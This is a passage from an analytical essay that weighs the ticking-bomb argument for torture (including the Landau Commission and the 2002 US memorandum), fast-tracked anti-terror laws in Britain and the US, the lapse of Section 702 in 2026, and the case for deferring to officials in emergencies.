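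The Frankfurt court that tried Daschner found that he had not exhausted milder options. A defender of the ticking-bomb argument can reply that there is always one more thing to try, so a reasonable belief that milder options have run out should be enough. The law of self-defence makes a similar allowance. But police holding a prisoner can usually consult colleagues and try other methods, which a person attacked in the street cannot do.

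### Multiplying the doubts

Suppose officials are 80 percent sure of each of the first five premises. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The officials would be confident of every step and still have only one chance in three of being right about the case.

The premises are probably not independent. A captured notebook that gives the date of an attack and the prisoner's part in it would support both of the first two. If the five premises were always all true or all false, the chance that all five hold would be 80 percent. But some premises are harder to satisfy together. An earlier deadline makes it less likely that torture will work in time, and evidence that proves the prisoner knows where the bomb is may also lead the police there without the prisoner's help. At worst, each premise fails in a different fifth of cases,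 and the chance that all five hold is zero.

A defender might accept the one-in-three figure and argue that those odds of saving a city still justify torturing one person. On a plain count of lives, that is correct. But the same count would justify torture at far lower odds, so the argument does not depend on the certainty Levin assumed. Luban asks whether officials may torture nine people for a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand, since that chance is worth ten lives on average. He also asks whether they may torture all 50 prisoners in a group if one of them might know where a terrorist leader is hiding. Someone who answers yes is no longer defending a rare exception for a known bomber.

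### Whether saving lives could justify it at all

Suppose instead that all five premises are true and everyone knows it. The moral argument for torture usually rests on a comparison with killing, which Henry Shue described in 1978 in order to criticise it. The argument is that killing an enemy soldier in a just war does more harm than torture usually does, and such killing is sometimes permissible, so torture must sometimes be permissible too. As Buha explains, the conclusion follows only if the amount of harm is all that matters. Shue thought it also mattered whether the victim could fight back, as a soldier can and a defenceless prisoner cannot.

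The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who defends torture in some such cases, rejects the contrast. He argues that a bomber who stays silent while the bomb ticks is still carrying out the attack, and can end both the attack and the torture by speaking. This is a good reply, but it applies only to a prisoner who is guilty and knows the answer. An innocent prisoner can't end the torture by telling the truth, because the interrogators won't believe it.

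Charles Fried argues in *Heaven* that torture is always wrong, even to avert a disaster. In 1978 he had written that a catastrophe might suspend ordinary judgments of right and wrong, but he later decided that this was a mistake. He doubts that anyone can say how many lives, or how much certainty, would be enough to justify torture. He also asks what should happen if a terrorist can withstand torture but would talk if officials tortured his young child.

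Levin answers that the child is innocent, while the terrorist chose to put others in danger. But then who may be tortured depends on more than the number of lives saved, and Levin got from Manhattan down to ten passengers by weighing the lives saved against the means used. If innocence can rule out torture that would save lives, Levin has to explain why human dignity could not rule it out as well.

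Fried openly accepts that if a case like Levin's ever occurred, officials who followed his rule would let the people of a city die. Many people who hate torture can't agree to that, and no argument on either side has settled the disagreement.

### Permissible once, lawful always

Steinhoff thinks torture can be justified but opposes torture warrants. These views are consistent because a person can be right to break a good law once, while a law permitting the same act would apply to thousands of officials who are wrong more often. According to Common Dreams (2009), Shue concluded that the difference between invented cases and real ones was "further reason why the existing prohibitions against torture should remain".

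Suppose that a country holds 10,000 terrorism suspects over some years, and that ten of them are real ticking-bomb cases. Officials recognise nine of the ten, but also wrongly see a ticking bomb in 5 percent of the other suspects. A judge then reviews each request to use torture, and rejects 90 percent of the mistaken requests and 10 percent of those for real cases.

| Prisoners | Real cases | Mistakes | Share that are real |
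|---|---|---|---|
| All suspects | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Officials ask to torture | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| The judge approves | About 8 | About 50 | 14% |

The judge makes a large difference, as Dershowitz argues, but about six in seven of the people the state tortures under warrant are still not ticking-bomb cases. The accuracy assumed for the judge here is also generous, because a judge who sees only what officials choose to submit will tend to share their mistakes, and would have very little time. In *Warming Up to Torture*, Dershowitz answers the objection that warrants are too slow by saying that a judge could issue a preliminary one within minutes and review the case more thoroughly later. This would solve the delay, but the judge would catch few false claims in those minutes, and the later review would come after the torture.

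Dershowitz compares torture with wiretapping. In the early 1960s, when the attorney general could approve national security wiretaps alone, the government tapped Martin Luther King's telephones. Dershowitz argues that no judge today would allow that, and that no agent would even ask. He also cites Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the authorities detained before the attacks of September 2001 after he aroused suspicion at a flying school. Government lawyers did not seek a national security warrant because they expected a judge to refuse. The Moussaoui case supports his claim that warrants restrain officials, but it also shows that they can do so when an attack really is coming. A warrant system for torture might therefore fail in the very case it was meant for.

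Richard Posner, a federal judge, preferred to keep the ban and tolerate breaches in extreme circumstances. Posner warned that once rules permitted torture, officials would test their limits: "Having been regularized, the practice will become regular." Justice Jackson had made a related argument in 1944, when the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States*. Jackson wrote that a military order ends with the emergency, but a judgment approving it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for anyone who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

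Dershowitz answers that the open approval in *Korematsu* helped to discredit the policy, since the judgment became a lesson in what courts must never do again. This argument has some merit, but the Supreme Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018. His argument against Posner is stronger. An unwritten understanding that the authorities will overlook torture in "extreme circumstances" sets no limit, because officials decide for themselves what is extreme.

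After 2001 the Bush administration approved coercive methods at the highest levels for a small number of prisoners, which gives some evidence of how advance approval works in practice. Fried regards such high-level approval as a stricter test than a magistrate's warrant, yet abuse spread well beyond those prisoners. The episode counts against part of Dershowitz's proposal, because he has written that explicit executive approval would serve some of the same purposes as a judge's warrant. He could reply that the approval was secret and that no neutral judge gave it.

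The way organisations work helps to explain the spread. In the hypothetical, one reluctant person both decides and acts. In a real agency, as Luban describes it, senior officials judge whether the danger is great enough and leave the details to subordinates, who learn only that the rules have changed. The philosopher Bob Brecher adds that torture would need trained specialists to work reliably within hours. They would have to be trained before any bomb was ticking, so the supposed exception would require a permanent profession. Even in Frankfurt, the detective threatened that a specially trained person would inflict pain on Gäfgen.

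The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has a different worry, which would remain even if officials followed the rules. He sees the ban on torture as a symbol of the principle that law does not rule by brutality, and expects other protections to weaken if the ban is lifted. The obvious reply is that law already permits police to use deadly force, and in some places permits executions, without becoming rule by brutality. Waldron's fear is hard to test. What happened in Israel is an easier test of the narrower prediction that a power created for rare cases will spread to ordinary ones.

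### Israel from 1987 to 1999

In 1987, Israel set up a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of its Supreme Court, to examine how its security service questioned terrorism suspects. Agents had used physical pressure for years and lied about it in court. According to Dershowitz, the commissioners saw three options: leave the service in a "twilight zone" outside the law, pretend that it obeyed the law while ignoring its violations, or bring its methods within the law. They chose the third and approved what they called a moderate measure of physical pressure.

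The commissioners turned to the defence of necessity for a legal basis. It excuses someone for breaking the law when that is the only way to prevent a serious harm and the act is reasonable and proportionate. The standard case is a person facing an unexpected emergency with no time to call the authorities. The commissioners applied the defence to a government agency that had time to plan and whose agents faced the same situation every week. Dershowitz noticed that the commissioners were inconsistent, because they refused to let necessity excuse the agents' perjury even though the agents had thought lying just as necessary to their work.

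The commissioners also dropped the deadline. They asked what difference it made, if the clock on a bomb was already running, whether the explosion was certain to come in five minutes or in five days. It makes a great deal of difference, because a longer *T* gives lawful methods time to succeed.

While teaching in Jerusalem in the late 1980s, Dershowitz condemned the Israeli security service's methods in his lectures. People of every political view responded with the ticking-bomb argument. He concluded that an extremely rare situation was being used to justify a pervasive system, and he first proposed warrants to limit torture to that situation. Israeli judges were horrified at the idea of approving torture in advance.

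On 6 September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical pressure. The judges recorded that terrorist attacks had killed 121 people and injured 707 between January 1996 and May 1998. Their president, Aharon Barak, wrote that a democracy must often "fight with one hand tied behind its back". According to Luban, interrogators had by then been torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives. The court hesitated to call the methods it banned torture, but however torture is defined, that figure is hard to reconcile with a rare emergency.

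The ruling corrected the commission's main legal error. The judges held that necessity could excuse an individual who had reacted to an emergency, but could not authorise a policy or supply rules for future interrogations. They still left the defence available to an interrogator facing prosecution, and they interpreted it loosely. It could apply even if the bomb was due to explode in several days, or perhaps weeks, as long as the danger was certain and there was no other way to prevent it.

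That is close to the last-window reading of imminence, which also allows the harm to be some way off. In 2017 and 2018 the court rejected petitions to prosecute interrogators who had used force, accepting that necessity could cover their actions. Dershowitz thinks it unfair to make interrogators guess how a court will later judge them. But that uncertainty also gives them a reason to hesitate, and the more reliably the necessity defence succeeds, the more it works like permission in advance.

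### The August 2002 memorandum

American officials studied the Israeli example. According to the Senate study, CIA lawyers drafted a paper in November 2001 suggesting that officers accused of torture could argue that it had been necessary to prevent imminent physical harm and that there had been no other way to prevent it. The agency had not yet opened its first secret prison, but its lawyers were already preparing a defence for an emergency they expected to recur.

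The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch, took up the idea in a memorandum to the White House dated 1 August 2002 and signed by the office's head, Jay Bybee. According to Scheppele, the memorandum defined torture so narrowly that little short of the worst injuries would qualify, and suggested that Congress could not limit how the president interrogated enemy prisoners. It added that even if both arguments failed, an interrogator could plead necessity or self-defence.

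In the passage on necessity, the lawyers named two things that would strengthen an interrogator's case: how sure officials were that the prisoner had information needed to prevent an attack, and how likely and how damaging the attack was. They did not list how soon the attack would come, so the defence could cover the interrogation of almost any senior member of al-Qaeda, since such people always knew something and the group always hoped to attack again. The Convention against Torture rules out emergencies as a justification, but the lawyers reasoned that Congress had not excluded the defence because it had left that clause out of the criminal statute.

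The lawyers were giving advice about interrogations that had not yet happened, so they turned a defence for people caught in an unforeseen crisis into an assurance for people planning ahead. The Israeli judges had criticised the old system for the same mistake three years earlier. The lawyers' motives can be defended, since they were writing less than a year after attacks that had killed almost 3,000 people, and many officials sincerely expected another.

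The memorandum leaked in June 2004, soon after the photographs from Abu Ghraib, and the administration disowned it within weeks. A replacement issued that December began by calling torture "abhorrent both to American law and values". It left out the discussion of necessity as not needed, without conceding that the discussion was wrong. In 2015 Congress restricted American interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual, with no exception for a ticking bomb.

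### What survives of the argument

Levin's story still shows, as he intended, that a rule against all torture would let a great many people die in some imaginable case. Some absolutists, like Fried, accept that consequence, and others give up the rule. Evidence from real interrogations cannot refute the story, because Levin fixed its facts in advance.

The ticking-bomb story does not support a standing power to torture, because the officials who would use that power never have the facts Levin assumes. The Landau Commission and the American lawyers both started with a bomb about to explode, but they wrote rules that applied even if the explosion was days away or had no date. They didn't need to invent a plot or lie about a deadline, because people approved these powers with an imminent explosion in mind.

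Dershowitz's complaint about hypocrisy also holds. A state that bans torture and then practises it in secret loses the benefit of the ban and has no control over the practice. Warrants are one answer. Another is for an official who believes a life depends on breaking the law to break it openly and face a court afterwards. Daschner, for example, recorded his order in the police file, and prosecutors used the note to charge him.

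## Anti-terror laws passed in days

Legislators who meet just after a terrorist attack know the danger is real, but they can't know whether another attack is coming soon or which new powers would help prevent it. Governments often respond with one large bill that combines urgent measures with others that could wait.

The table lists four laws that followed attacks and one that followed a court ruling. The day counts run from the attack or ruling to the president's signature or royal assent.

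| Law | Trigger | Days to enactment | Time in the legislature | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act (UK) | Birmingham bombings, 21 November 1974 | 8 | One day in each house | No recorded vote on its principle |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force (US) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 7 | One day | Senate 98–0, House 420–1 |
| USA PATRIOT Act (US) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 | About three weeks, but two days for the final text | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 |
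| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act (UK) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 94 | About a month | Large Commons majorities, defeats in the Lords |
| Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act (UK) | European court ruling, 8 April 2014 | 100 | Four days | Commons 436–49 on the timetable |

The 2014 Act took the longest to arrive, yet Parliament had less time for it than for the British law of 2001.

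### The "temporary" Act of 1974

The Birmingham bombs killed 21 people in two pubs, seven weeks after a similar attack in Guildford. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) was in the middle of a bombing campaign, so people had good reason to fear more attacks. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, admitted that the powers in the bill were "draconian". The bill let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, banned the IRA in Great Britain and let ministers expel people from there to Northern Ireland.

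The case for urgency was strongest for longer detention, because the police were looking for bombers at the time. The ban on the IRA was less pressing, since murder and bombing were already crimes. The law professor Brice Dickson told the inquiry behind the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) that the Act gave the police in Northern Ireland extra arrest powers, even though they had received a special arrest power the year before.

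As with the Tonkin resolution, officials had prepared before the crisis. Clive Walker, another law professor, told the inquiry that the Home Office had drawn up contingency plans during 1973. He objected only to ministers keeping the plans secret until "the vigilance of Parliament was at its lowest ebb". If MPs had seen a draft in 1973, they could have examined it calmly and still passed it within days of an attack.

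The police soon used the new detention power on suspects in the Guildford bombing. Four people confessed in custody and spent almost 15 years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1989. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not hold suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. The government kept the power and opted out of that part of the European Convention on Human Rights.

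### Force and surveillance after 11 September

The White House asked Congress for authority to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Over three days of negotiation, Congress narrowed this to force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September and anyone who had harboured them. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, later wrote that the administration had tried, minutes before the vote, to extend the authority to action inside the United States, and that he had refused.

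The president could have defended the country that week without the authorisation, because the Constitution already lets a president repel an attack. A quick vote did show allies and enemies that Congress supported a response. But American bombing of Afghanistan began only on 7 October, and adding an end date would have taken no extra time. Barbara Lee, the only member to vote no, warned against "an open-ended war with neither an exit strategy nor a focused target". Presidents of both parties later used the authorisation in Yemen, Somalia and Syria, sometimes against groups that had not existed in 2001.

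Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft of what became the PATRIOT Act about a week after the September 11 attacks. He wanted it passed within days, but Congress took five weeks. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but House leaders replaced it with a text close to the Senate's. By the time of the final votes, letters containing anthrax had closed congressional offices.

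Some of the Act dealt with problems that could have mattered the next day. It made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, and let agents monitor a suspect who kept changing phones. Other parts had little to do with preventing a second attack. One let police in any criminal investigation search a home and tell the owner later. Congress gave that power no end date, and police used it mostly in drug cases.

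Section 215, which members of Congress approved as an urgent tool in the autumn of 2001, let the government demand business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 the NSA used it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls, a programme few of those members could have foreseen. The public learned of it only in 2013, from Edward Snowden's leaks. The next year a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported that it knew of no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

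### Detention without trial in Britain

The British government faced a real legal problem after 11 September. It could not deport foreign terrorism suspects to countries where they might face torture, and it often could not prosecute them, because the evidence was secret or inadmissible. Part 4 of the 2001 Act let the Home Secretary detain these suspects indefinitely without trial.

The gap dated from at least 1996, when the European Court of Human Rights ruled on deportation. The attacks made it look far more dangerous, which is a fair reason to address it, but they don't explain the rest of the Act. The campaign group Liberty told the Lords inquiry that the Act also included powers to share information for ordinary criminal investigations, and that a comprehensive terrorism law had come into force only months earlier. In 2008 the government used the Act's asset-freezing power against Landsbanki,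 a failed Icelandic bank.

The detainees, most of them in London's Belmarsh prison, challenged Part 4. On 16 December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but objected that the government locked up foreign suspects while leaving British ones, who might be just as dangerous, at liberty. The detainees were also free to go to any country that would take them, which was hard to square with the claim that they were too dangerous to release. Three of the four suicide bombers who attacked London in July 2005 were British-born, so the government could not have detained those three under Part 4.

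The judgment did not free anyone, because British courts can declare a statute incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. Part 4 was due to lapse in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it. Ministers waited about two months, then introduced a bill for control orders. These orders restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet, and they covered British citizens too. Parliament passed the bill in 17 days, after a final sitting of about 36 hours. JUSTICE, a legal reform group, complained to the Lords inquiry that the rush came from "an artificial deadline" set by the government's own emergency law of 2001.

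### The questions the Lords wanted answered

The 2009 inquiry counted more than 30 bills that governments had rushed through Parliament over about 20 years, on subjects from terrorism to dangerous dogs. One witness estimated that these made up under 5 percent of all bills. Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE could not recall Parliament refusing any request to rush a bill in 20 or 30 years.

After the Omagh bombing of August 1998, ministers recalled Parliament, which passed an anti-terror bill in two days. Its main provision let courts treat a senior police officer's opinion as evidence that someone belonged to a banned group. More than ten years later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales could find no case there that had used it. The bill also contained what Blair called "long-held plans" to criminalise conspiracies to commit offences abroad. Sir John Chilcot, who later chaired the Iraq Inquiry,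 said officials are tempted to add "one or two things from the back pocket" to a fast-moving bill.

The committee accepted that Parliament must sometimes hurry. It asked that ministers who wanted a fast track explain:

- why it was necessary;
- what justified it for each part of the bill;
- how they had made as much time as possible for scrutiny;
- how far outside groups had been able to influence the policy;
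- whether the bill had a sunset clause, and if not, why not;
- what arrangements existed for reviewing the law afterwards;
- whether existing law would be enough;
- whether the relevant parliamentary committees had been able to examine it.

The committee also wanted a presumption in favour of sunset clauses, and a review of each law within two years. The second question is the most useful, because one urgent clause can otherwise get a whole bill rushed through. In the rule for deciding whether to wait, each clause has its own *d*, the added chance of disaster from delay, and there is no case for rushing a clause whose *d* is close to zero.

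The list has no question about when the government first knew of the problem or what would happen if Parliament took longer. John McEldowney, a law professor, had proposed that ministers explain the consequences of a refusal, but the committee did not adopt this as a separate question.

The government agreed to justify fast-tracking any bill, both in a statement and in the bill's notes, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). If a minister's justification is poor, the Lords committee can only advise the House not to suspend its rule against taking two stages of a bill in one day. Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained in a more recent debate recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record, that ministers had again left some of the committee's questions unanswered.

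### Who used up the hundred days in 2014

The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act covered communications data, meaning who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. A 2006 European directive required telephone and internet companies to keep such data. On 8 April 2014 the European Court of Justice struck the directive down, which cast doubt on the British regulations based on it.

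For 93 days after the ruling, the government announced no new law and told companies that the regulations were still in force. On 10 July the Home Secretary, Theresa May, published a draft bill and said that Parliament had to pass emergency legislation before its summer break. According to the *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 Explanatory Notes*, ministers introduced the bill on Monday 14 July, the Commons took all its remaining stages on Tuesday, and the Lords finished on Thursday, when it received royal assent. The public and Parliament had seven days to consider the legislation, out of the 100 between the ruling and the Act.

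MPs argued about those 93 days before they debated the bill itself, as Hansard's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill (Business of the House)* (2014) records. James Brokenshire, the security minister, said the government had needed clarity about the judgment. Jack Straw, a former Home Secretary, called the judgment an "incredibly dense text" that was not obviously a reason to legislate. Sir Malcolm Rifkind, who chaired the Intelligence and Security Committee, added that winning support from all the main parties took time.

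These are fair reasons for some delay, but not for having nothing ready. The Conservative MP David Davis noted that German and Romanian courts had already rejected data retention, and that the EU's data protection supervisor had condemned the directive in 2010. Ministers could have drafted a bill for the likely result. Davis understood that the two coalition parties had spent the three months arguing with each other. Julian Huppert, a Liberal Democrat, confirmed a disagreement but said it was about a wider surveillance bill that his party had blocked.

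A comparison with 2008 also counts against the government. That year, the Law Lords restricted the use of anonymous witnesses, which put convictions for serious crimes at risk. The Law Society estimated that about six weeks passed between that ruling and a new Act, and the government used some of that time to consult outside lawyers. Still, the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, thought six hours of Commons debate was too little.

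Huppert accepted that the 2014 bill was urgent, having spoken to companies himself, but asked the minister, Brokenshire, what would go wrong if Parliament waited until September to pass it. Brokenshire replied that companies' co-operation was at risk and that "there may be legal challenge", but gave no date and no example of lost data.

Lord Butler, who had led the 2004 review of intelligence on Iraq, made the government's case better than its ministers did. In Hansard's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2014), he supported the bill because companies might otherwise feel obliged to destroy data they no longer needed for business, including evidence of crimes. But he said it "beggars belief" that ministers could reach their decision one week before the Commons' summer break but not three weeks before it. They had discussed the problem with Microsoft and Yahoo, so they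 could have discussed it with parliamentary committees.

The risk of deletion was probably real and may have been growing, since a British court case against the regulations was under way that week. Yet the country had waited 14 weeks without any loss that ministers could describe, which suggests that *d* for one more week was small. Duncan Hames, another Liberal Democrat, proposed using that week. The Commons was due to sit until the following Tuesday, and members could have moved the end-of-term debate or stayed longer. The Lords had two more weeks.

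Caroline Lucas, the Green MP, called the emergency "totally manufactured". That is a fair description of the claim that the Commons had only one day, because ministers had used up the time themselves and then presented a holiday they could have postponed as a deadline. It goes too far for the bill as a whole, since waiting until the autumn might have meant losing evidence. The ministers' motive is less clear. Privacy International's *The history of DRIPA 2014* argues that governments had long wanted to avoid asking Parliament for these powers. Butler raised, but did not endorse, a similar suspicion that ministers preferred to "bounce Parliament" after committees had criticised their 2012 surveillance bill.

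The bill also contained provisions that the ruling had not made urgent, including some that explicitly applied British interception law to companies based abroad. According to Hansard's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill*, the minister in the Lords said that this only spelled out existing law and that some foreign companies had started to question their obligations. The Constitution Committee accepted the need for urgent legislation on data retention but could not see why these clauses needed to be fast-tracked, according to UK Parliament's *Handling of Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014).

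Open Rights Group's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014* makes the weaker argument that Germany had no replacement law and had not suffered repeated terrorist attacks. Most investigations that use retained data concern other crimes, and a country can lose evidence without suffering an attack.

### The court ruling of 2015

The Act was due to expire at the end of 2016. An amendment to end it in 2014 failed by 454 votes to 56, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014). Brokenshire argued that an earlier expiry would force MPs to decide before they had seen an independent review of surveillance powers. This was a reasonable objection to a limit of a few months, but a one-year limit would have answered it.

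Davis and the Labour MP Tom Watson, who had complained that members had 47 minutes to submit amendments in the normal way, took the government to court. They won on 17 July 2015, exactly a year after the Act became law. The High Court's *Order* (2015) declared the Act's main section inconsistent with European law because it did not limit the use of the data to serious crime or require a court or independent body to approve access. A committee with a few weeks to examine the bill might have caught these defects.

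The judges postponed the effect of their order until after 31 March 2016. Davis and Watson had suggested 1 January, but the court in *Davis & Ors v SSHD* thought this too soon for Parliament to examine a replacement thoroughly, saying that "legislation enacted in haste is more prone to error". The Home Secretary appealed (Proud, 2015, *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department*), and the Court of Appeal sent questions to the European Court of Justice. In December 2016 the European court ruled against general data retention, ten days before the Act expired.

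The 2014 Act's replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, passed much more slowly. Three reviews shaped the draft, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2016), who had carried out one of them because the 2014 Act required it. King and Lock (2016) note in *Investigatory Powers Bill* that the government published the draft in November 2015 and Parliament then spent just under nine months on the bill. The sunset clause forced a proper debate, but it did not shrink the power, because the new Act also let ministers order companies to keep records of the internet services people used.

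### The case for haste

After an attack, nobody can safely assume that no others are planned. The IRA kept bombing after Birmingham, and in October 2001 few members of Congress could have known that the anthrax letters had no connection to al-Qaeda. A legislator who votes to wait will be blamed if people die the next week, and the blame will be fair if the proposed power could have saved them.

Sir Joseph Pilling, a retired senior civil servant, asked the Lords inquiry to imagine Jenkins responding to Birmingham by setting up a committee to report in late 1975, with a law to follow in 1977 or 1978. Pilling is right that the public would not have accepted that delay, but Parliament could still have spent weeks scrutinising the bill. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society told the same inquiry that governments often had a case for moving fast but moved faster than necessary.

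The evidence that rushed laws turn out badly is also weaker than critics suggest. The Law Society told the committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad", but the only redundant or unworkable example its witness could name was the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. The unused evidence rule of 1998 and the High Court's ruling on the 2014 Act are further examples. But nobody has systematically compared rushed laws with similar laws passed at normal speed, and ordinary bills also contain plenty of mistakes.

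The better argument against haste is that governments add non-urgent provisions to urgent bills. In July 2014, Parliament could have protected existing data with a short Act lasting six months and left the provisions on foreign companies for the autumn. Splitting a bill this way gives a government acting in good faith everything it needs before the deadline.

### Whether emergency powers recede

A bad law passed quickly does more harm the longer it lasts, and the economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that such laws tend to last. He wrote that government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to where it would otherwise have been, because officials defend their new powers and the public gets used to them. Scholars call this the ratchet effect.

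The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who argue for deferring to governments in emergencies, deny that any such general tendency exists. They find the proposed mechanisms unconvincing and point out that Americans' civil liberties have expanded over the long run, despite repeated wars. A power may also survive because it proved useful.

The powers' survival alone can't settle the dispute. Parliament kept renewing the 1974 powers through the 1980s, but the IRA was still killing people. The Terrorism Act 2000 is better evidence because it made many of those powers permanent two years after the main peace agreement in Northern Ireland. Even then, ministers could point to international terrorism as a new reason for keeping them.

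Sunset clauses offer a cleaner test, since they make a power's survival depend on a fresh decision. If each term lasts *s* years and legislators renew with probability *p* each time, the power lasts on average

*s* / (1 − *p*)

years. A power that expires every six months but has a 95 percent chance of renewal will last ten years on average. At a 50 percent chance, it will last one. A short term therefore protects the public only if renewal is in real doubt. Dickson told the Lords inquiry that the 1974 renewals "gave the impression of being effective", but that debates were short and MPs received little evidence of how the police had used the powers. Lord Baker, a former Home Secretary, valued the debates, though he conceded that Parliament had always approved renewal.

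Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two, Section 215 and the power to keep wiretapping suspects who switch telephones, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, after the Snowden leaks.

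All three remaining powers lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had voted to extend them, and the Senate passed its own version in May by 80 votes to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders abandoned the bill. The lapse is a counterexample to the claim that emergency powers never end, though investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before it. The powers lapsed more because of Trump's quarrel with the FBI over its surveillance of a former campaign adviser than because of any finding that the emergency was over.

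The strongest form of the ratchet thesis is therefore false. Detention without trial ended in 2005, and bulk collection of telephone records ended in 2015. It took a court defeat to end the first and a leak to end the second, because the expiry dates in the statutes were not enough by themselves. Higgs's milder claim, that powers do not fully recede, fits most of these laws.

### Section 702 in late 2026

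Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their messages with Americans. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It lapsed on 12 June 2026 after attempts to extend it temporarily failed with opposition from both parties, as Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported.

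Collection did not stop, because a special court approves it a year at a time and the law lets it continue until the current approval runs out. The court gave that approval in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and companies must still hand over data. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted that lawmakers had long warned about a lapse, but that people disagreed about what it would mean.

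In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Some members want to do so through the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that the Democratic majority arriving in January would probably reform the programme. Many critics want agents to need a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, still favour acting before the new majority arrives. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that privacy advocates complain this ignores the voters. By 18 November Congress had not settled whether to include the measure in the defence bill.

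If the court's approval runs for a full year, collection can continue until about March 2027, roughly two months after the new Congress meets. Companies might challenge their orders before then. Two months is little time to pass a disputed bill, but it is more than ten times as long as Parliament had in July 2014, and this time legislators know the date in advance.

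## Whether to trust officials who say time is short

When the intelligence chiefs asked Congress in November to restore Section 702, legislators had to decide how much to trust them. Deference means accepting an official's judgment of the facts without checking it independently. Judges and legislators have often deferred in emergencies, and Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that they are usually right to.

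### The case for deference

Posner and Vermeule argue from consequences. They say the president commands people trained to counter threats, and a hierarchy can act faster and keep secrets better than a legislature or a court. Judges and legislators know less about security, and much of what they would need to know is secret. Posner and Vermeule therefore want judges to uphold an emergency measure if the government has any rational basis for it, which in practice means almost always.

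According to a summary of the book on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they see little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters, on average, even when the president is wrong. This is the most important step in the argument, because a check that catches no errors only adds delay.

Critics had warned that panic drives emergency policy, that elected governments place the burden on minorities, and that powers grow in emergencies and remain afterwards. The lawyer Aziz Huq reviewed the book unfavourably in the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, but called its answers to all three warnings "cogent". The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 is strong evidence for the second warning, but it is a single case.

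Vermeule has separately disputed the view that fear and patriotic feeling make legislators hand over massive powers whether or not anyone can justify them. His position finds some support in September 2001, when members of Congress narrowed the authority to use force within days of the attacks.

Posner and Vermeule are right to compare institutions, because even if presidents make mistakes in emergencies, the people who would check them might make more.

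### What officials know and what they tell

Officials usually know more than anyone else about a threat, but that helps the public only if they report what they know accurately. Kaufmann argues that before the Iraq war, control of intelligence let the White House mislead the people who were supposed to judge its case for war.

Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002, the administration released part of the intelligence estimate on Iraq but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret. In one of these, the State Department's analysts declined to predict when Iraq would finish "activities it does not now see happening". The administration did not declassify the dissents until July 2003.

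Officials also quoted witnesses selectively. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995, told UN officials that Iraq had lied to inspectors about its past work. The administration cited that, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war. It also kept secret Abu Zubaydah's statement to interrogators that al-Qaeda's leaders had discussed working with Saddam Hussein and rejected the idea.

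Kaufmann also accuses officials of coercing analysts, but that charge is less well supported. Numerous analysts complained of pressure, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that it had changed their judgements. The secrecy was also incomplete. A few members of Congress read the classified estimate, though they could not quote its dissents in public.

Kaufmann found that none of the more than 30 senators and 100 representatives who attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002 questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. Officials had removed the best counter-arguments from the case they presented, and few politicians wanted to look soft on national security. These reasons weaken the argument, which Posner and Vermeule could make, that the hearings prove legislators add nothing. If checks fail because legislators lack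 information, giving them the information is a more direct remedy than dropping the checks. Secrets shared with hundreds of people tend to leak, but a government can reduce that risk by briefing a small committee, provided the briefing includes the dissents.

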